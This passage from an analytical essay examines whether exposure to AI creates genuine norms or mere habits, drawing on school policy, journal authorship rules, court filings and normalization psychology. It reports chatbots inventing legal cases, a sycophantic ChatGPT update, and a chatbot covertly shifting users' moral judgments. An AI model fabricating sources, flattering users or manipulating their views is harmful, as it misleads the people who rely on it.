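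Politics also explains some of the change. The city had a new mayor and a new chancellor, and Klein describes a nationwide backlash against technology in schools. Hidalgo (2026) concludes in *NYC's DOE AI Ban?*, an analysis for the civic technology group BetaNYC, that parents forced the policy. Hidalgo is right that parents pushed for the change, but overstates the case in writing that the March guidelines "restricted nothing", given what they told teachers about grading. Keri Rodrigues, who leads a national parents' organization, complained that parents had been promised a say but were given a finished policy.

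There was little evidence on whether AI helps or harms learning. Mamdani said he had yet to see a study showing that AI benefits younger students, apart from research sponsored by companies that stand to profit. K-12 Dive reports that Stanford University's SCALE Initiative looked at more than 1,100 papers on AI in schools and found only 20 that measured its effect on students or teachers. Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026) reports that city officials also admitted they had little hard data on how much AI their schools were using. The city had plenty of contact with AI but had recorded little of it, and it put the burden of proof on the companies selling the tools.

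The city plans to do better this year by having a coalition of students, parents, teachers and experts study the moratorium and the high school pilots, then publish recommendations. The pilots run in at most five classes per high school, so the city could compare those classes with classes outside the pilots. The school system is in effect running its own staged release, almost four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public.

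The moratorium's critics disagree about which students it will harm. Jean-Claude Brizard, who runs the education nonprofit Digital Promise, told Klein that better-off children will learn to use AI at home while poor children fall behind. Kelly Clancy, who founded a group of parents wary of AI in schools, objected instead that high school students in the pilots would be "guinea pigs for big tech".

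### What happened in other schools

Few schools had rules on AI at first. RAND found that 18% of US principals reported guidance on AI from their school or district in the 2023–24 school year. The figure was 25% in the lowest-poverty schools and 13% in the highest-poverty ones.

By 2026 about half of US middle and high schools had an AI policy, according to Stanford HAI, but the policies differed. Boston, in *AI in Academia*, gives the split as 28% that allow AI in some circumstances and 22% that prohibit it. Only 6% of teachers called their school's policy clear, and 47% of students had wanted to use AI for a task without knowing whether they were allowed to (Constantin, 2026). In a survey that Education Week (2026) reported, 58% of teachers had received no guidance on using AI for grading and feedback, and most of the guidance teachers did receive was informal.

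Students bear much of the burden of this uncertainty. In RAND's December 2025 survey, 64% of high school students worried about being accused of using AI to cheat (Prothero, 2026, *Students Are Worried That AI Will Hurt Their Critical Thinking Skills*). Teachers can't easily check such an accusation, in part because OpenAI has withheld a watermark it developed for ChatGPT's text.

In the same survey, students' own expectations were far from the rules. In December 2025, 46% of middle school students and at least 60% of high school students used AI for homework, but only 9% and 7%, respectively, said their schools permitted it. Most didn't think brainstorming or looking up facts with AI was cheating, and only 45% thought using it to get homework answers was. Parents may not know about this conflict, since psychoftech found that only 9% of teenagers' parents thought their child regularly used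 AI for schoolwork.

US schools don't yet have a norm for AI use in homework, in the sense of a shared expectation. Some places have rules, and people nearly everywhere have formed habits. New York's moratorium covers what happens in school, so it doesn't change this much. When a reporter asked how the city would deal with students who use AI to cheat at home, Samuels promised more support for teachers and more conversations with parents.

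### Authorship and disclosure in research

By mid-January 2023, seven weeks after ChatGPT's release, *Nature*'s reporters had found at least four papers and preprints that listed the chatbot as an author. By the end of the month, both *Nature* and *Science* had announced that they would not accept an AI system as an author. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises publishers, took the same position in February, reasoning that an AI tool can't take responsibility for the work. Most publishers still follow this policy, according to Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026).

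The journals could respond quickly to ChatGPT because they already required authors to answer for their papers. How far researchers could use AI was a harder question, and editors learned something from experience. *Nature* allowed AI as long as authors disclosed it, while *Science* prohibited any text from ChatGPT. In November 2023, *Science* replaced its prohibition with a disclosure requirement.

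In 2026 both rules came under strain in mathematics because AI began to produce results itself. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) write that a language model can now generate a decent and sometimes excellent result within an hour, with little or no human help. If so, the AI may have contributed more to a paper than the people who sign it, even though it can't be listed as an author.

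Researchers and companies have tried several ways around this. *What does generative AI mean for science?*, by Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett, reports that in February four physicists published a paper with a fifth author, an OpenAI employee listed "on behalf of" ChatGPT 5.2. In May the paper that solved the Erdős unit distance problem, a famous question in geometry, listed only "OpenAI" as its author. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the Computational Complexity bloggers that the whole company had achieved the result, and that it would be wrong to single out the people who happened to prompt the model and check the proof at the end. That is a reasonable point about credit, but it weakens responsibility, because a company can correct or withdraw a paper, but readers with questions about the proof need a person to ask.

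Mathematicians responded with the Leiden Declaration, which proposed rules for AI in their field. Sloman (2026) reported on it at the start of June in *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*. Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?* reports that thousands have signed it, but finds little consensus on who should get credit when a machine contributes to a discovery. The declaration reserves authorship for humans, and some mathematicians refused to sign because they think an AI system that generates a valid proof should sometimes count as its author. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* defends the declaration's position as a political statement and accepts that it doesn't follow from the concept of an author.

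The Leiden Declaration also emphasizes transparency, and some mathematicians are pressing their colleagues to disclose how they use AI. In *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) describes checking every new paper in two fields during one week of September for a statement about AI, and writing politely to some authors about their responsibility to report their methods properly.

Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants journals and conferences to go further and require detailed disclosures. He opens the essay with his own: he used a model to find examples and legal precedents, to help with the bibliography, and to remind him of words he could define but not recall, and he wrote all the text himself. Hardly anyone could have drafted a good disclosure form in 2022, because nobody knew then that mathematicians would use AI for tasks as different as remembering a word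 and proving a theorem. Disclosure is therefore a better example of learning through contact with AI than the rule on authorship.

So far, most of the burden has fallen on referees, because AI has made papers easy to produce but checking them still takes a lot of work. Hiring committees can also learn less about a candidate from a list of papers. Etingof and Gerovitch suggest relying more on talks, oral examinations and collaborative work. They also want the profession to respect mathematicians who choose not to use AI at all.

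A young mathematician who needs journal publications has to accept a journal's rules, but AI companies can refuse them because they can post a proof on their own websites and many people will read it. When OpenAI listed only itself as the author of the unit distance paper, it didn't need any journal's permission.

### Court filings

Courts learned about the risks of AI from lawyers who trusted it too much. In March 2023, two lawyers suing the airline Avianca in New York filed a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. One of them later said he hadn't known the chatbot could make cases up. In June, Judge Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, but said there is nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool for assistance. By then, Judge Brantley Starr in Texas had begun requiring every lawyer who appeared before him to certify either that no AI had drafted any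 part of a filing or that a person had checked any AI-drafted text against a traditional legal source.

Other judges wrote their own versions, but not all courts wanted a new rule. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi proposed a similar certificate in November 2023 and dropped it the following June, after lawyers objected that existing rules already covered the issue. Their objection was reasonable, because a lawyer who signs a brief in federal court already vouches for the law in it, even if another person or an AI wrote the first draft.

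Judges and lawyers learned from contact with chatbots that the tools can invent material, more than they learned a new norm. Even that fact has spread slowly. By late 2025, Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris who collects decisions about invented material in court filings, had found hundreds of decisions. In each case, an opponent or a judge had to spend time looking for something that didn't exist. Lawyers can't opt out of these rules if they want to practice.

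### Why these are mostly use norms

Schools, journals and courts have all made rules for the people they already had power over. A school can tell a teacher not to grade with AI, and a judge can fine a lawyer, but neither can tell OpenAI how ChatGPT should behave. In the clearest example, chatbots invented court cases and presented them as real. Judges had power over the lawyers who filed them, so they made lawyers check the cases they cited. People already knew that chatbots shouldn't invent cases, and the rules about filings did nothing to stop chatbots from doing so.

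The expectation that an AI tutor should help students think without giving them the answer comes closest to a behavior norm that arose in the same way. New York chose its five pilots partly for their commitment to keeping students as "the primary thinker in the classroom". One of them, the mathematics tool Edia, coaches students step by step and prompts them to explain their reasoning. Some evidence supports this preference. Among the 20 studies that measured effects, SCALE found more promising results for tutors that give hints than for chatbots that simply answer.

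New York City will remove a whole product from its schools if the vendor can't turn off an AI feature that fails the city's standards. Mamdani also offered to work with vendors that want to meet the standards. This gives developers a reason to change their systems' behavior to satisfy a public institution that answers to voters. It is probably the best case that contact with AI can produce a norm for AI behavior.

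The norm covers only products that schools buy, but students mostly use general chatbots. In RAND's survey, 61% of high school students reported using them, far more than reported using AI tools built for tutoring. In July 2025, OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT that asks questions and gives hints, but students could switch it off at any time, and plain answers remained the default. Schools had no way to make hints the default for students at home.

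The norms for using AI support OpenAI's premise that people make better rules after they have some experience with AI. New York's second policy draws finer distinctions than its first, and *Science* was right to drop a prohibition it had written in a hurry. But these norms give much less support to the claim that society is deciding how AI should behave. Parents who dislike New York's moratorium can petition an elected mayor, but if they dislike ChatGPT's default behavior, they can complain to OpenAI or stop using it. OpenAI also moves faster. It replaced ChatGPT's default model twice in nine weeks in the spring of 2026, while New York took more than three and a half years to arrive at a policy that it may change next summer.

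## How exposure can make a released behavior seem acceptable

Someone who dislikes ChatGPT's default behavior may complain or leave, or may just get used to it. If enough people get used to it, the complaints stop, which looks like agreement. Critics of iterative deployment call this normalization, meaning that people come to accept a behavior because it has become common or familiar, without any new reason to approve of it.

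At least four psychological processes could make a behavior seem acceptable once it is released. People may infer that a common behavior is right, keep a product's default settings, stop reacting to what they see every day, or stop wanting an alternative that isn't available. The evidence is much stronger for some of these processes than for others, and most of it comes from outside AI.

### Inferring that what is common is right

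Psychologists distinguish beliefs about what people do from beliefs about what they ought to do. Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas (2023) found that most people blur the two. In a test of how readily people associate concepts, participants strongly linked "common" with "moral". In later experiments, participants inferred one from the other and confused the two when recalling what they had seen.

*The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic* (Lindstrom, Jangard and colleagues, 2018) reports nine experiments on whether making a behavior more common changes how people judge it. Karolinska Institutet (2017) describes a public goods game in which each player either contributes money to a shared pot or keeps it, and participants judge the choices after each round. Participants judged a choice as more moral when more players made it, even when the choice was selfish. *People Update Their Injunctive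 Norm and Moral Beliefs* (Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar effect in six studies with 2,671 people, where just reading that a behavior was common or uncommon changed participants' moral beliefs about it.

*Normality*, a study by Bear and Knobe, suggests how much a behavior's commonness might affect whether people see it as normal. They divided 92 people into three groups and asked about 20 everyday quantities, such as hours of television a day. One group guessed the average, another gave the ideal, and the third said what was normal. People put the average at four hours of television but the normal amount at about three. For 70% of the quantities, the normal amount fell between the average and the ideal. In a model fitted to the logarithms of the answers, the average had a coefficient of 0.70 and the ideal 0.33. If the perceived average rose by 10% and the ideal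 stayed the same, the model would predict a rise of about 7% in what people call normal.

The experiment compared 20 quantities at one time, so it didn't show anyone's view changing. Bear and Knobe nevertheless argued in Gulf News' *Caught in the normalisation trap* that as Donald Trump kept doing things people had once found outlandish, his actions would come to seem more normal and therefore less bad. The experiment didn't test whether seeming more normal makes an action seem less bad, because participants judged only what was normal. People's sense of the ideal also limits how far exposure can shift what seems normal. If users go on thinking that a chatbot shouldn't flatter them, the amount of flattery they consider normal should stay below the amount they get.

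Surveys outside the laboratory find the same association. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* reports a correlation of 0.84, across 150 behaviors in particular situations, between how common people think a behavior is and how appropriate they find it. *The common-is-moral association is stronger among less religious people* reports a similar tendency among more than 35,000 people in 31 countries, who rated questionable behaviors such as cheating on taxes. But people also do things more often because they approve of them, so these correlations don't show how much commonness itself contributes to approval.

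A chatbot's default behavior becomes common because one company chose it, so the number of people who encounter it, even if it is millions, is very little evidence that it is a good idea. A common practice is often better evidence when people made up their own minds about it, or at least could have. If all the neighbors boil their tap water, for example, there is probably a reason.

Commonness also can't fully explain how norms change, because rare practices sometimes win approval. Unmarried couples who lived together caused a scandal in Sweden in the mid-1800s, but most Swedish couples now live together before marrying, if they marry at all. *Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) proposes that arguments about harm, fairness and liberty drive such changes, and tests this on 33 moral issues with survey data from 94 societies. It also cites an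 earlier finding that opinion on 27 issues changed in almost the same pattern in the United States and the United Kingdom over half a century. If arguments matter this much, a chatbot behavior that nobody can defend may remain unpopular even when every chatbot does it.

### Staying with the default

In an experiment published in 2003, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would donate their organs. 42% agreed when they had to opt in, 82% remained donors when they had to opt out, and 79% said yes when they had to choose without a default. This suggests that the opt-in figure was low because of the form, not because of people's views. Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues later combined 58 studies of defaults and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, which is large for such a small intervention.

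Defaults affect what people do, but they don't necessarily change what people think. A developer that judges how many users like a chatbot's default personality by how many keep it will therefore overestimate. But a default can also lead to real acceptance later. Some people take it as a recommendation. It also makes a behavior common by keeping many people on the same setting, and others may then take that as a sign that the behavior is right.

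### Getting used to it

The psychologist Robert Zajonc showed in 1968 that people come to like things more when they see them repeatedly. Robert Bornstein's 1989 review of 208 such experiments found an average correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking. Most of these experiments used material such as unfamiliar words, shapes and photographs of faces, which nobody has a moral objection to.

In a 2023 study, Raunak Pillai, Lisa Fazio and Daniel Effron texted headlines about corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals, to 607 Americans as they went about their daily lives. After 15 days, people rated the misdeeds they had already read about as less unethical than new ones. They were generally more lenient the more often they had seen a headline, apparently in part because their emotional reaction had weakened.

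This is the best evidence that familiarity alone can soften a moral judgment. But reading that a company harmed animals is different from having a chatbot talk down to you. Repetition can also make a behavior more irritating. The users who cancelled their subscriptions because GPT-5.2 Instant told them to breathe had presumably been told this more than once.

### Wanting what is available

The philosopher Jon Elster gave the classic account of how wishes adapt to circumstances in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference, which forms without the person noticing or intending it. He argued against judging a society by how well it satisfies people's wants, since people may want only what that society lets them have. The same objection applies to a developer that cites its users' satisfaction as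 proof that it built the right thing.

In a study published in 2018, Kristin Laurin found that people in San Francisco viewed a ban on selling plastic water bottles more favorably just after it took effect than just before, although they had hardly had time to learn anything about how it worked.

In an earlier experiment, Laurin, Aaron Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons found that people who read that a lower speed limit would definitely come into force became more favorable to it, while those who read that it would probably come into force became less favorable. People seem to resist a change if they might still prevent it and accept it if they can't. If so, developers can encourage people to accept AI by how they talk about it, as OpenAI's Wojciech Zaremba does when he compares it to fire. A company that treats each behavior as provisional should expect more objections, which iterative deployment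 needs in order to work.

People who depend on a product have more reason to adjust their wishes to it. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week trial with 981 ChatGPT users in 2025 and found that those who used it more also reported more emotional dependence. However, participants chose how much to use it, so people already inclined to depend on it may have used it more.

### The argument in privacy law

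Writers on privacy have developed the normalization critique much further than writers on AI. *Privacy Nicks* (Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan, 2024) defines a "nick" as a use of technology that exposes people a little more but carries little risk of immediate harm. A "chop" carries a serious and immediate risk, such as a face-search app that helps stalkers. People notice chops, and lawmakers sometimes stop them, but hardly anyone opposes nicks.

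They argue that each nick accustoms people to being watched a bit more. American courts decide what counts as a violation partly by asking how much privacy people reasonably expect, so when expectations fall, legal protection falls too. In the end, they write, "the test of what privacy law allows is whatever people will tolerate." A company can then get away with a chop that would once have caused an outcry, and the next nicks start from there.

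One of their examples is Face ID, which unlocks an iPhone by scanning its owner's face. They consider it well designed because it keeps the face data encrypted on the phone. But they worry that the millions of people who now have their faces scanned many times a day may mind less when a shop or an employer wants to do it.

The evidence for this is weaker than the argument. Hartzog and his coauthors draw on research into repeated exposure, work by Bear and Knobe, and studies of how people rationalize their own choices. They concede that "questions remain about whether this dynamic exists", how common it is and how deep it goes. Following the same people for years would be the best test, but they think the law can't wait for the results. That may justify acting early, but it doesn't show that people's views change in this way. They also take strong sales of Amazon's Ring doorbell cameras as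 a sign that the cameras didn't alarm people much, but sales reflect the views of buyers, not those of the neighbors and delivery drivers the cameras film.

The legal part of the argument doesn't depend on the psychology. According to *Social Norms in Fourth Amendment Law*, courts often refuse to rule on a new form of surveillance until the relevant norms are clear, and by waiting they let whoever is already using the technology shape those norms.

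OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 was a large, sudden change, and users noticed the flattery within days. If the privacy argument also applies to AI, OpenAI could have reached the same level of flattery in ten small steps without much protest. Nobody has shown that this happens with a chatbot, but frequent small releases would make it more likely, even if no one at the company intended it.

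### How Google outlasted its critics

*The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (Zuboff, 2019) describes a deliberate strategy that technology companies use to win acceptance in four stages: incursion, habituation, adaptation and redirection. A company first takes something without asking. It continues while lawsuits and investigations proceed slowly, and people get used to the practice through some mixture of agreement, helplessness and resignation. The company makes concessions where it has to, then finds a new way to pursue the same goal. *Shock and plunder* (Coyne, 2020) quotes Zuboff's remark that public relations can "buy time for gradual habituation to once-outrageous facts".

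Her main case is Street View, Google's project to photograph the world's streets, which began in 2007. In 2009, residents of the English village of Broughton blocked one of its camera cars. The next year, German officials announced that the cars had also been collecting personal data from private Wi-Fi networks. Google first denied this, then admitted capturing whole emails and passwords. A US investigation ended in 2012 with a $25,000 fine against Google for obstructing it. Google kept Street View running throughout and settled with 38 states for $7 million in 2013.

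Zuboff's history shows convincingly that a company can outlast its opponents. It offers less support for her claim about habituation, because her account of Street View contains no measurements of public opinion. She herself writes that Google escaped punishment because there was too little law to protect people, not because society agreed with what it was doing.

Resistance also achieved more than Zuboff implies when she calls Google's concessions "superficial". Google lowered its cameras in Japan and blurred faces and license plates. In Germany, nearly 250,000 households had their homes blurred, and Google stopped updating its pictures there in 2011, though it resumed in 2023. Hafermalz (2021), in *Book Review*, criticizes Zuboff for a deterministic view of people and technology. The German households are a good example of what that view misses.

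Opinion research on privacy suggests that many people are resigned to losing control of their data rather than persuaded that this is acceptable. In a 2015 survey of 1,506 Americans, Joseph Turow, Michael Hennessy and Nora Draper found that 58% wanted control over what marketers could learn about them but had come to accept that they had little. Anyone who looked only at these people's behavior would conclude that they didn't mind.

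### News Feed and Google Glass

Facebook introduced News Feed on September 5, 2006. Before that, users had to visit a friend's page to see what was new. News Feed listed all their friends' new photos, friendships and breakups on the home page. Within days, hundreds of thousands of Facebook's roughly ten million users had joined a protest group. Mark Zuckerberg first responded with a post titled "Calm down. Breathe. We hear you." Three days after the launch, he apologized and added privacy controls, but he kept News Feed.

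The protest faded and people used the site more. In *The Facebook Effect*, David Kirkpatrick reports that page views rose from 12 billion in August to 22 billion in October. The increase wasn't all due to News Feed, since students had returned from summer break and Facebook had opened to the general public in late September. Still, News Feed became the main way people used Facebook, and other social networks copied it.

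In 2013, Google began selling Google Glass, glasses with a small display and a camera, to selected buyers for $1,500. Some bars banned it, and people called its wearers "Glassholes". Google stopped selling it to consumers in January 2015 but kept making a version for workplaces.

News Feed benefited from every process that favors normalization. All Facebook users got it at once, so it was common from the first day. It was the default, and nobody could switch it off. People saw it every time they logged in, and leaving meant losing touch with their friends. Glass, by contrast, remained rare, and people had to buy it.

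The two products also differed in who benefited. A Facebook user who lost some privacy could also keep up with her friends more easily. With Glass, the benefits went to the wearer, while the people being filmed got none and could object on the spot or throw the wearer out. So News Feed may have succeeded partly because users found they liked it, and comparing the two products can't separate that effect from normalization.

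A third product makes normalization look less automatic. In November 2007, Facebook launched Beacon, which told users' friends what they had bought on other websites. It came from the same company, had much the same users and enrolled people by default. After protests, Facebook made Beacon opt-in within a month, then shut it down in 2009. Default enrollment wasn't enough to save a feature that gave users so little in return.

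Hartzog and his coauthors think the victory over Google Glass was short-lived, because people have greeted newer smart glasses with more excitement than horror. They interpret this as a change in norms. It may be, but Meta's Ray-Bans also cost far less than Glass did and look like ordinary sunglasses, so some people who would still object to a camera on a stranger's face may not notice it.

People can also change their minds after exposure for good reasons. Before Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilization (IVF), was born in 1978, critics such as the bioethicist Leon Kass argued that the procedure was an unethical experiment on the child, because nobody could know whether the child would be healthy. Millions of children have since been born through IVF, and most of them are healthy, so that objection is now much weaker. In a 2024 Gallup poll, 82% of Americans said IVF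 was morally acceptable, but only 49% said the same of destroying the spare embryos it produces. If familiarity alone had changed people's minds, they should have become more accepting of both, since clinics have done both for decades.

### Whether using AI changes what people accept

People who use AI tend to view it more favorably. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), for example, found that members of the public who used generative AI more often were more supportive of building AI systems with subjective experience and less inclined to ban them. Using AI may have changed their minds, but people who already like AI are also more likely to use it. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026), which uses a Pew Research Center survey to look for a link between use and attitudes, notes that a survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between these explanations.

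An experiment can test whether exposure to AI changes people's opinions of it, because the researchers decide who gets the AI. *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025) gave people different AI tools for online discussions and asked for their opinions of AI before and after. On one opinion question, none of the four tools changed answers by a statistically significant amount. The largest change, 0.23 points, came from a tool that offered suggestions. The margin of error for that change runs from just below zero to almost half a point, so the experiment could have missed a real effect.

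Chatbots can change people's moral judgments when instructed to. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed some moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to shift their views and other scenarios with a chatbot given no such instructions. The persuasive chatbot shifted their judgments by about 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations, and the effect was even larger two weeks later. Participants didn't realize that it was trying to persuade them. The true effects are probably smaller, because these are very large and the sample was very small. The ordinary conversations didn't change participants' judgments, which counts slightly against the idea that contact alone is enough to change them. But the scenarios weren't about how chatbots should behave, which is what the normalization critique concerns.

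Researchers could test the critique more directly with existing methods. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) measured the moral inclinations of 124 people at the start, a week later when some discussed dilemmas with a chatbot, and two weeks after that. A similar study could give people a flattering or a preachy chatbot for a few months and ask them at intervals how they think a chatbot should treat them.

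The clearest before-and-after comparison is evidence against normalization. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) reports two representative surveys of adults in Switzerland, one of 1,514 people in early 2022 and one of another 1,488 in the summer of 2023, after ChatGPT's release. Respondents said whether AI should make seven kinds of decision, including approving loans, diagnosing patients and releasing prisoners. On average, the share of answers calling this "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30%, and the share saying only humans should decide rose from 18% to 26%.

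By the second survey, 45% of respondents had tried ChatGPT. But the two surveys had different respondents, so the study can't show that anyone who tried it became more critical. Baumann and colleagues suspect that news coverage of chatbots' mistakes contributed a lot to the change. Also, the questions were about AI making decisions that affect people's lives, which few respondents would have experienced through ChatGPT.

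### What the polls do and don't measure

Americans haven't become more positive about AI as its use has spread. According to the Pew Research Center, the share of adults who had ever used ChatGPT rose from 18% in mid-2023 to 34% in mid-2025. Over the same two years, the share who felt more concerned than excited about AI went from 52% to 50%. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly. In November 2026, Our World in Data compared five surveys and found that more Americans were negative than positive about AI in all of them.

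These polls count against the simplest version of the critique, in which people come to approve of AI in general because it is everywhere, but they can't rule out a more modest effect. Another 16% of adults tried ChatGPT between 2023 and 2025. If trying it made people 30 percentage points less likely to be mainly concerned, which would be a huge effect, national concern would have fallen by only about five points. A few worrying news stories could easily have offset that drop.

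People can also be uneasy about AI in general and still accept particular behaviors. Someone can tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast and never wonder whether a chatbot should remember what she told it last month, praise her questions or offer to do more at the end of every answer. In the Swiss survey, acceptance varied widely even among the decisions AI might make. Around 40% of respondents found it entirely acceptable for AI to identify fake news, but only about 3% accepted AI ending a patient's therapy without human oversight.

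The normalization critique is mostly about these smaller behaviors, and changes in opinion on them are hard to track because there is usually no record of what people thought before the release. By the time a pollster asks about one of them, many respondents will have had months to get used to it.

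## How to tell a discovered norm from a habit

When people stop objecting to something a chatbot does, they may have learned that it is good, or they may just have got used to it. Only if they learned something can anyone say that they discovered a norm. To discover something, people must be able to get it wrong, and they need a method that is more likely to lead them to a right answer than to a wrong one. Philosophers and economists have written about such methods, mostly long before chatbots existed. Their work suggests four tests:

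- People tried real alternatives.
- Those affected could object, and somebody had to listen.
- The outcome doesn't merely reflect the starting point.
- People can still undo the practice once it has settled.

### What counts as a norm

Cristina Bicchieri, a philosopher at the University of Pennsylvania, distinguishes social norms from habits by what people expect of each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) explains that, on her account, people follow a social norm because they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to. They would stop if those beliefs changed. Brushing your teeth every morning is a habit, because you would do it whatever your neighbors did.

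Her account needs adjusting for AI, since a chatbot doesn't care what other chatbots do. The developer follows or breaks the norm. OpenAI might limit its chatbot's flattery partly because it believes that its rivals do the same and that the public expects it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives a definition that is easier to apply, from Geoffrey Brennan and three coauthors. A principle is a norm in a group, they say, if a significant share of the members agree with it and a significant share know that others agree.

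A group can agree without knowing it. In 1972, Robyn Dawes described a survey in which all the landlords were willing to rent to an unmarried couple but guessed that only half of other landlords would be. Chatbot users could be in the same position if each disliked flattery but thought everyone else enjoyed it. They would share an opinion but not a norm, and none would expect much support for a complaint. Most polls on AI can't detect this because respondents give only their own views. Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber developed a better method in 2013. They asked people how socially appropriate an action was and paid them for matching the most common answer, so people had a reason to report what they thought others believed.

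A norm can also be real and still be bad. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, gives the example of honor killing. Everyone might be better off without the practice, but a family that abandons it alone faces ridicule and exclusion, so the norm persists. Even if a survey found that nearly everyone now expected chatbots to behave in a certain way, we would have to look at how the norm came about to tell whether people had learned anything.

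### Trying alternatives

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that a society should allow "different experiments of living" because people are fallible and should find out in practice what different ways of life are worth. He accepted that custom is some evidence of what earlier people learned. But he thought their experience might have been too narrow, they might have misread it, or the custom might not suit someone in other circumstances. He also thought that a person who does something merely because it is the custom "makes no choice".

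Most people who keep a chatbot's default behavior haven't compared it with anything else, so they haven't run an experiment in Mill's sense. Someone who has tried several of ChatGPT's optional personalities comes closer, although OpenAI chose the options. New York City's schools came closer still, since they tried a block, then fairly open use, then a partial moratorium.

Mill defended people's freedom to experiment at their own risk, in matters that mainly concern themselves. Experiments with chatbots often go beyond that limit. A student who hands in a machine-written essay, for example, puts some of the burden of her experiment on the teacher who has to grade it. Mill also expected people to choose their own experiments, but a new chatbot default applies to users who didn't ask for it.

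### Who gets to interpret the results

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson turned Mill's idea into an account of how whole societies learn. People who approve of a new norm will call the change progress. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, Anderson (2023) proposes to avoid this circularity by judging how the norm changed. If people changed it because of something they learned, that is a reason to think the new norm is better. She names reducing bias and carrying out experiments in living as two ways to find better norms.

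Elizabeth Anderson's 1991 article on John Stuart Mill used Mill's own life as its main example of an experiment in living, as Schliesser (2024) recalls in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*. Mill's father raised him on the principles of Jeremy Bentham, who measured the good by amounts of pleasure. At 20, Mill fell into a depression. He recovered partly by reading Wordsworth's poetry, and concluded that Bentham's idea of happiness had left something out. Mill could learn from this because Bentham's theory implied that his upbringing should have made him happy, and it hadn't. A developer can't learn in this way if it takes praise as support for a new behavior and complaints as a sign that users need time to adjust, because no reaction would count against the behavior.

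Schliesser notes that this kind of experiment is personal, since Mill designed part of it, lived through it and drew the conclusion himself. In a society, different people may do each of these, and Anderson (2014) argues in *The Quest for Free Labor* that this affects what the society learns. After slavery ended, Haiti, Jamaica and the United States each experimented with systems of free labor. Formerly enslaved people contested the terms, and in every case they won more freedom than the moral arguments of many white abolitionists would have given them. Anderson concludes that societies are more likely to correct their moral biases when everyone affected helps set up and interpret the experiment.

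Another of her examples shows why contact alone can't be relied on. John Newton, who later wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace", captained slave ships, so he had as much first-hand experience of the slave trade as almost any free man. *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, an article about one of her lectures, reports that he was deeply religious but had no scruples about his work. He came to look back on it with horror only once a movement had begun to seriously challenge the trade.

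Van de Poel wants the people in an experiment to have influence over it because that is fairer to them. Anderson adds that their influence makes the conclusion more likely to be right. By that standard OpenAI's experiment is weak, because ChatGPT's users don't help design it or interpret the results, and neither do job applicants whose letters an employer's chatbot sorts. The New York parents who opposed an AI reading tutor had more say, though only after their children had begun using it.

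The slavery cases have a weakness as evidence for Anderson's method. Everyone now knows which side was right, so it is easy to say that people learned. When people disagree about whether a chatbot should discourage a user from cutting off her family, they have no agreed answer to check their conclusion against. A good process makes a good norm more likely but doesn't guarantee one.

### What competition can find out

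A defender of iterative deployment might say that the market already does this, since people who dislike ChatGPT can switch to Claude or Gemini. The best version of this argument comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. His *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), a translation of a 1968 lecture, describes competition as a way to find facts that would otherwise remain unknown or unused. Competition is useful when its results are unpredictable, just as nobody would hold a race if they already knew who would win, and it works by disappointing people's expectations.

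The cancellations over GPT-5.2 Instant fit this description well. OpenAI presumably didn't expect customers to leave because the chatbot told them to breathe, and it found out because they were free to leave. But competition showed only that some customers disliked the behavior enough to go. The teacher and the job applicant aren't the customers here, so they have nothing to cancel. If every chatbot flatters its users because flattery sells, competition will show only how well it sells.

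Hayek didn't claim that markets settle moral questions, and he denied that a market generally satisfies the ends most people consider more important before less important ones. He also thought that competition finds particular, temporary facts, unlike science, which looks for general ones. A norm against flattery is supposed to outlast this year's products, so it is unlike the facts he thought markets find.

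He has a good objection to setting any test for discovery. He thought it unfair to compare a market with an ideal that nobody knows how to reach, and wanted to compare it with the other methods available. By that standard, releasing a chatbot and watching what happens is clearly better than having a few employees guess what people will like. But developers could also give different groups different versions for longer, or pay a panel of people who don't use the product to judge it.

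### Undoing a settled practice

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the main obstacle to correcting a technology, now known as the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, people can change a technology easily but don't know its effects well enough to see what needs changing. By the time they do, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British royal commission on motor cars in the 1900s, which thought the worst problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads. The commission couldn't foresee how thoroughly people would rebuild their towns and working lives around driving.

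To deal with this problem, Collingridge advised people to make decisions whose effects are easy to monitor and whose mistakes are easy to correct. He didn't think better forecasting would solve it. OpenAI agrees, and software is easier to correct than a road network.

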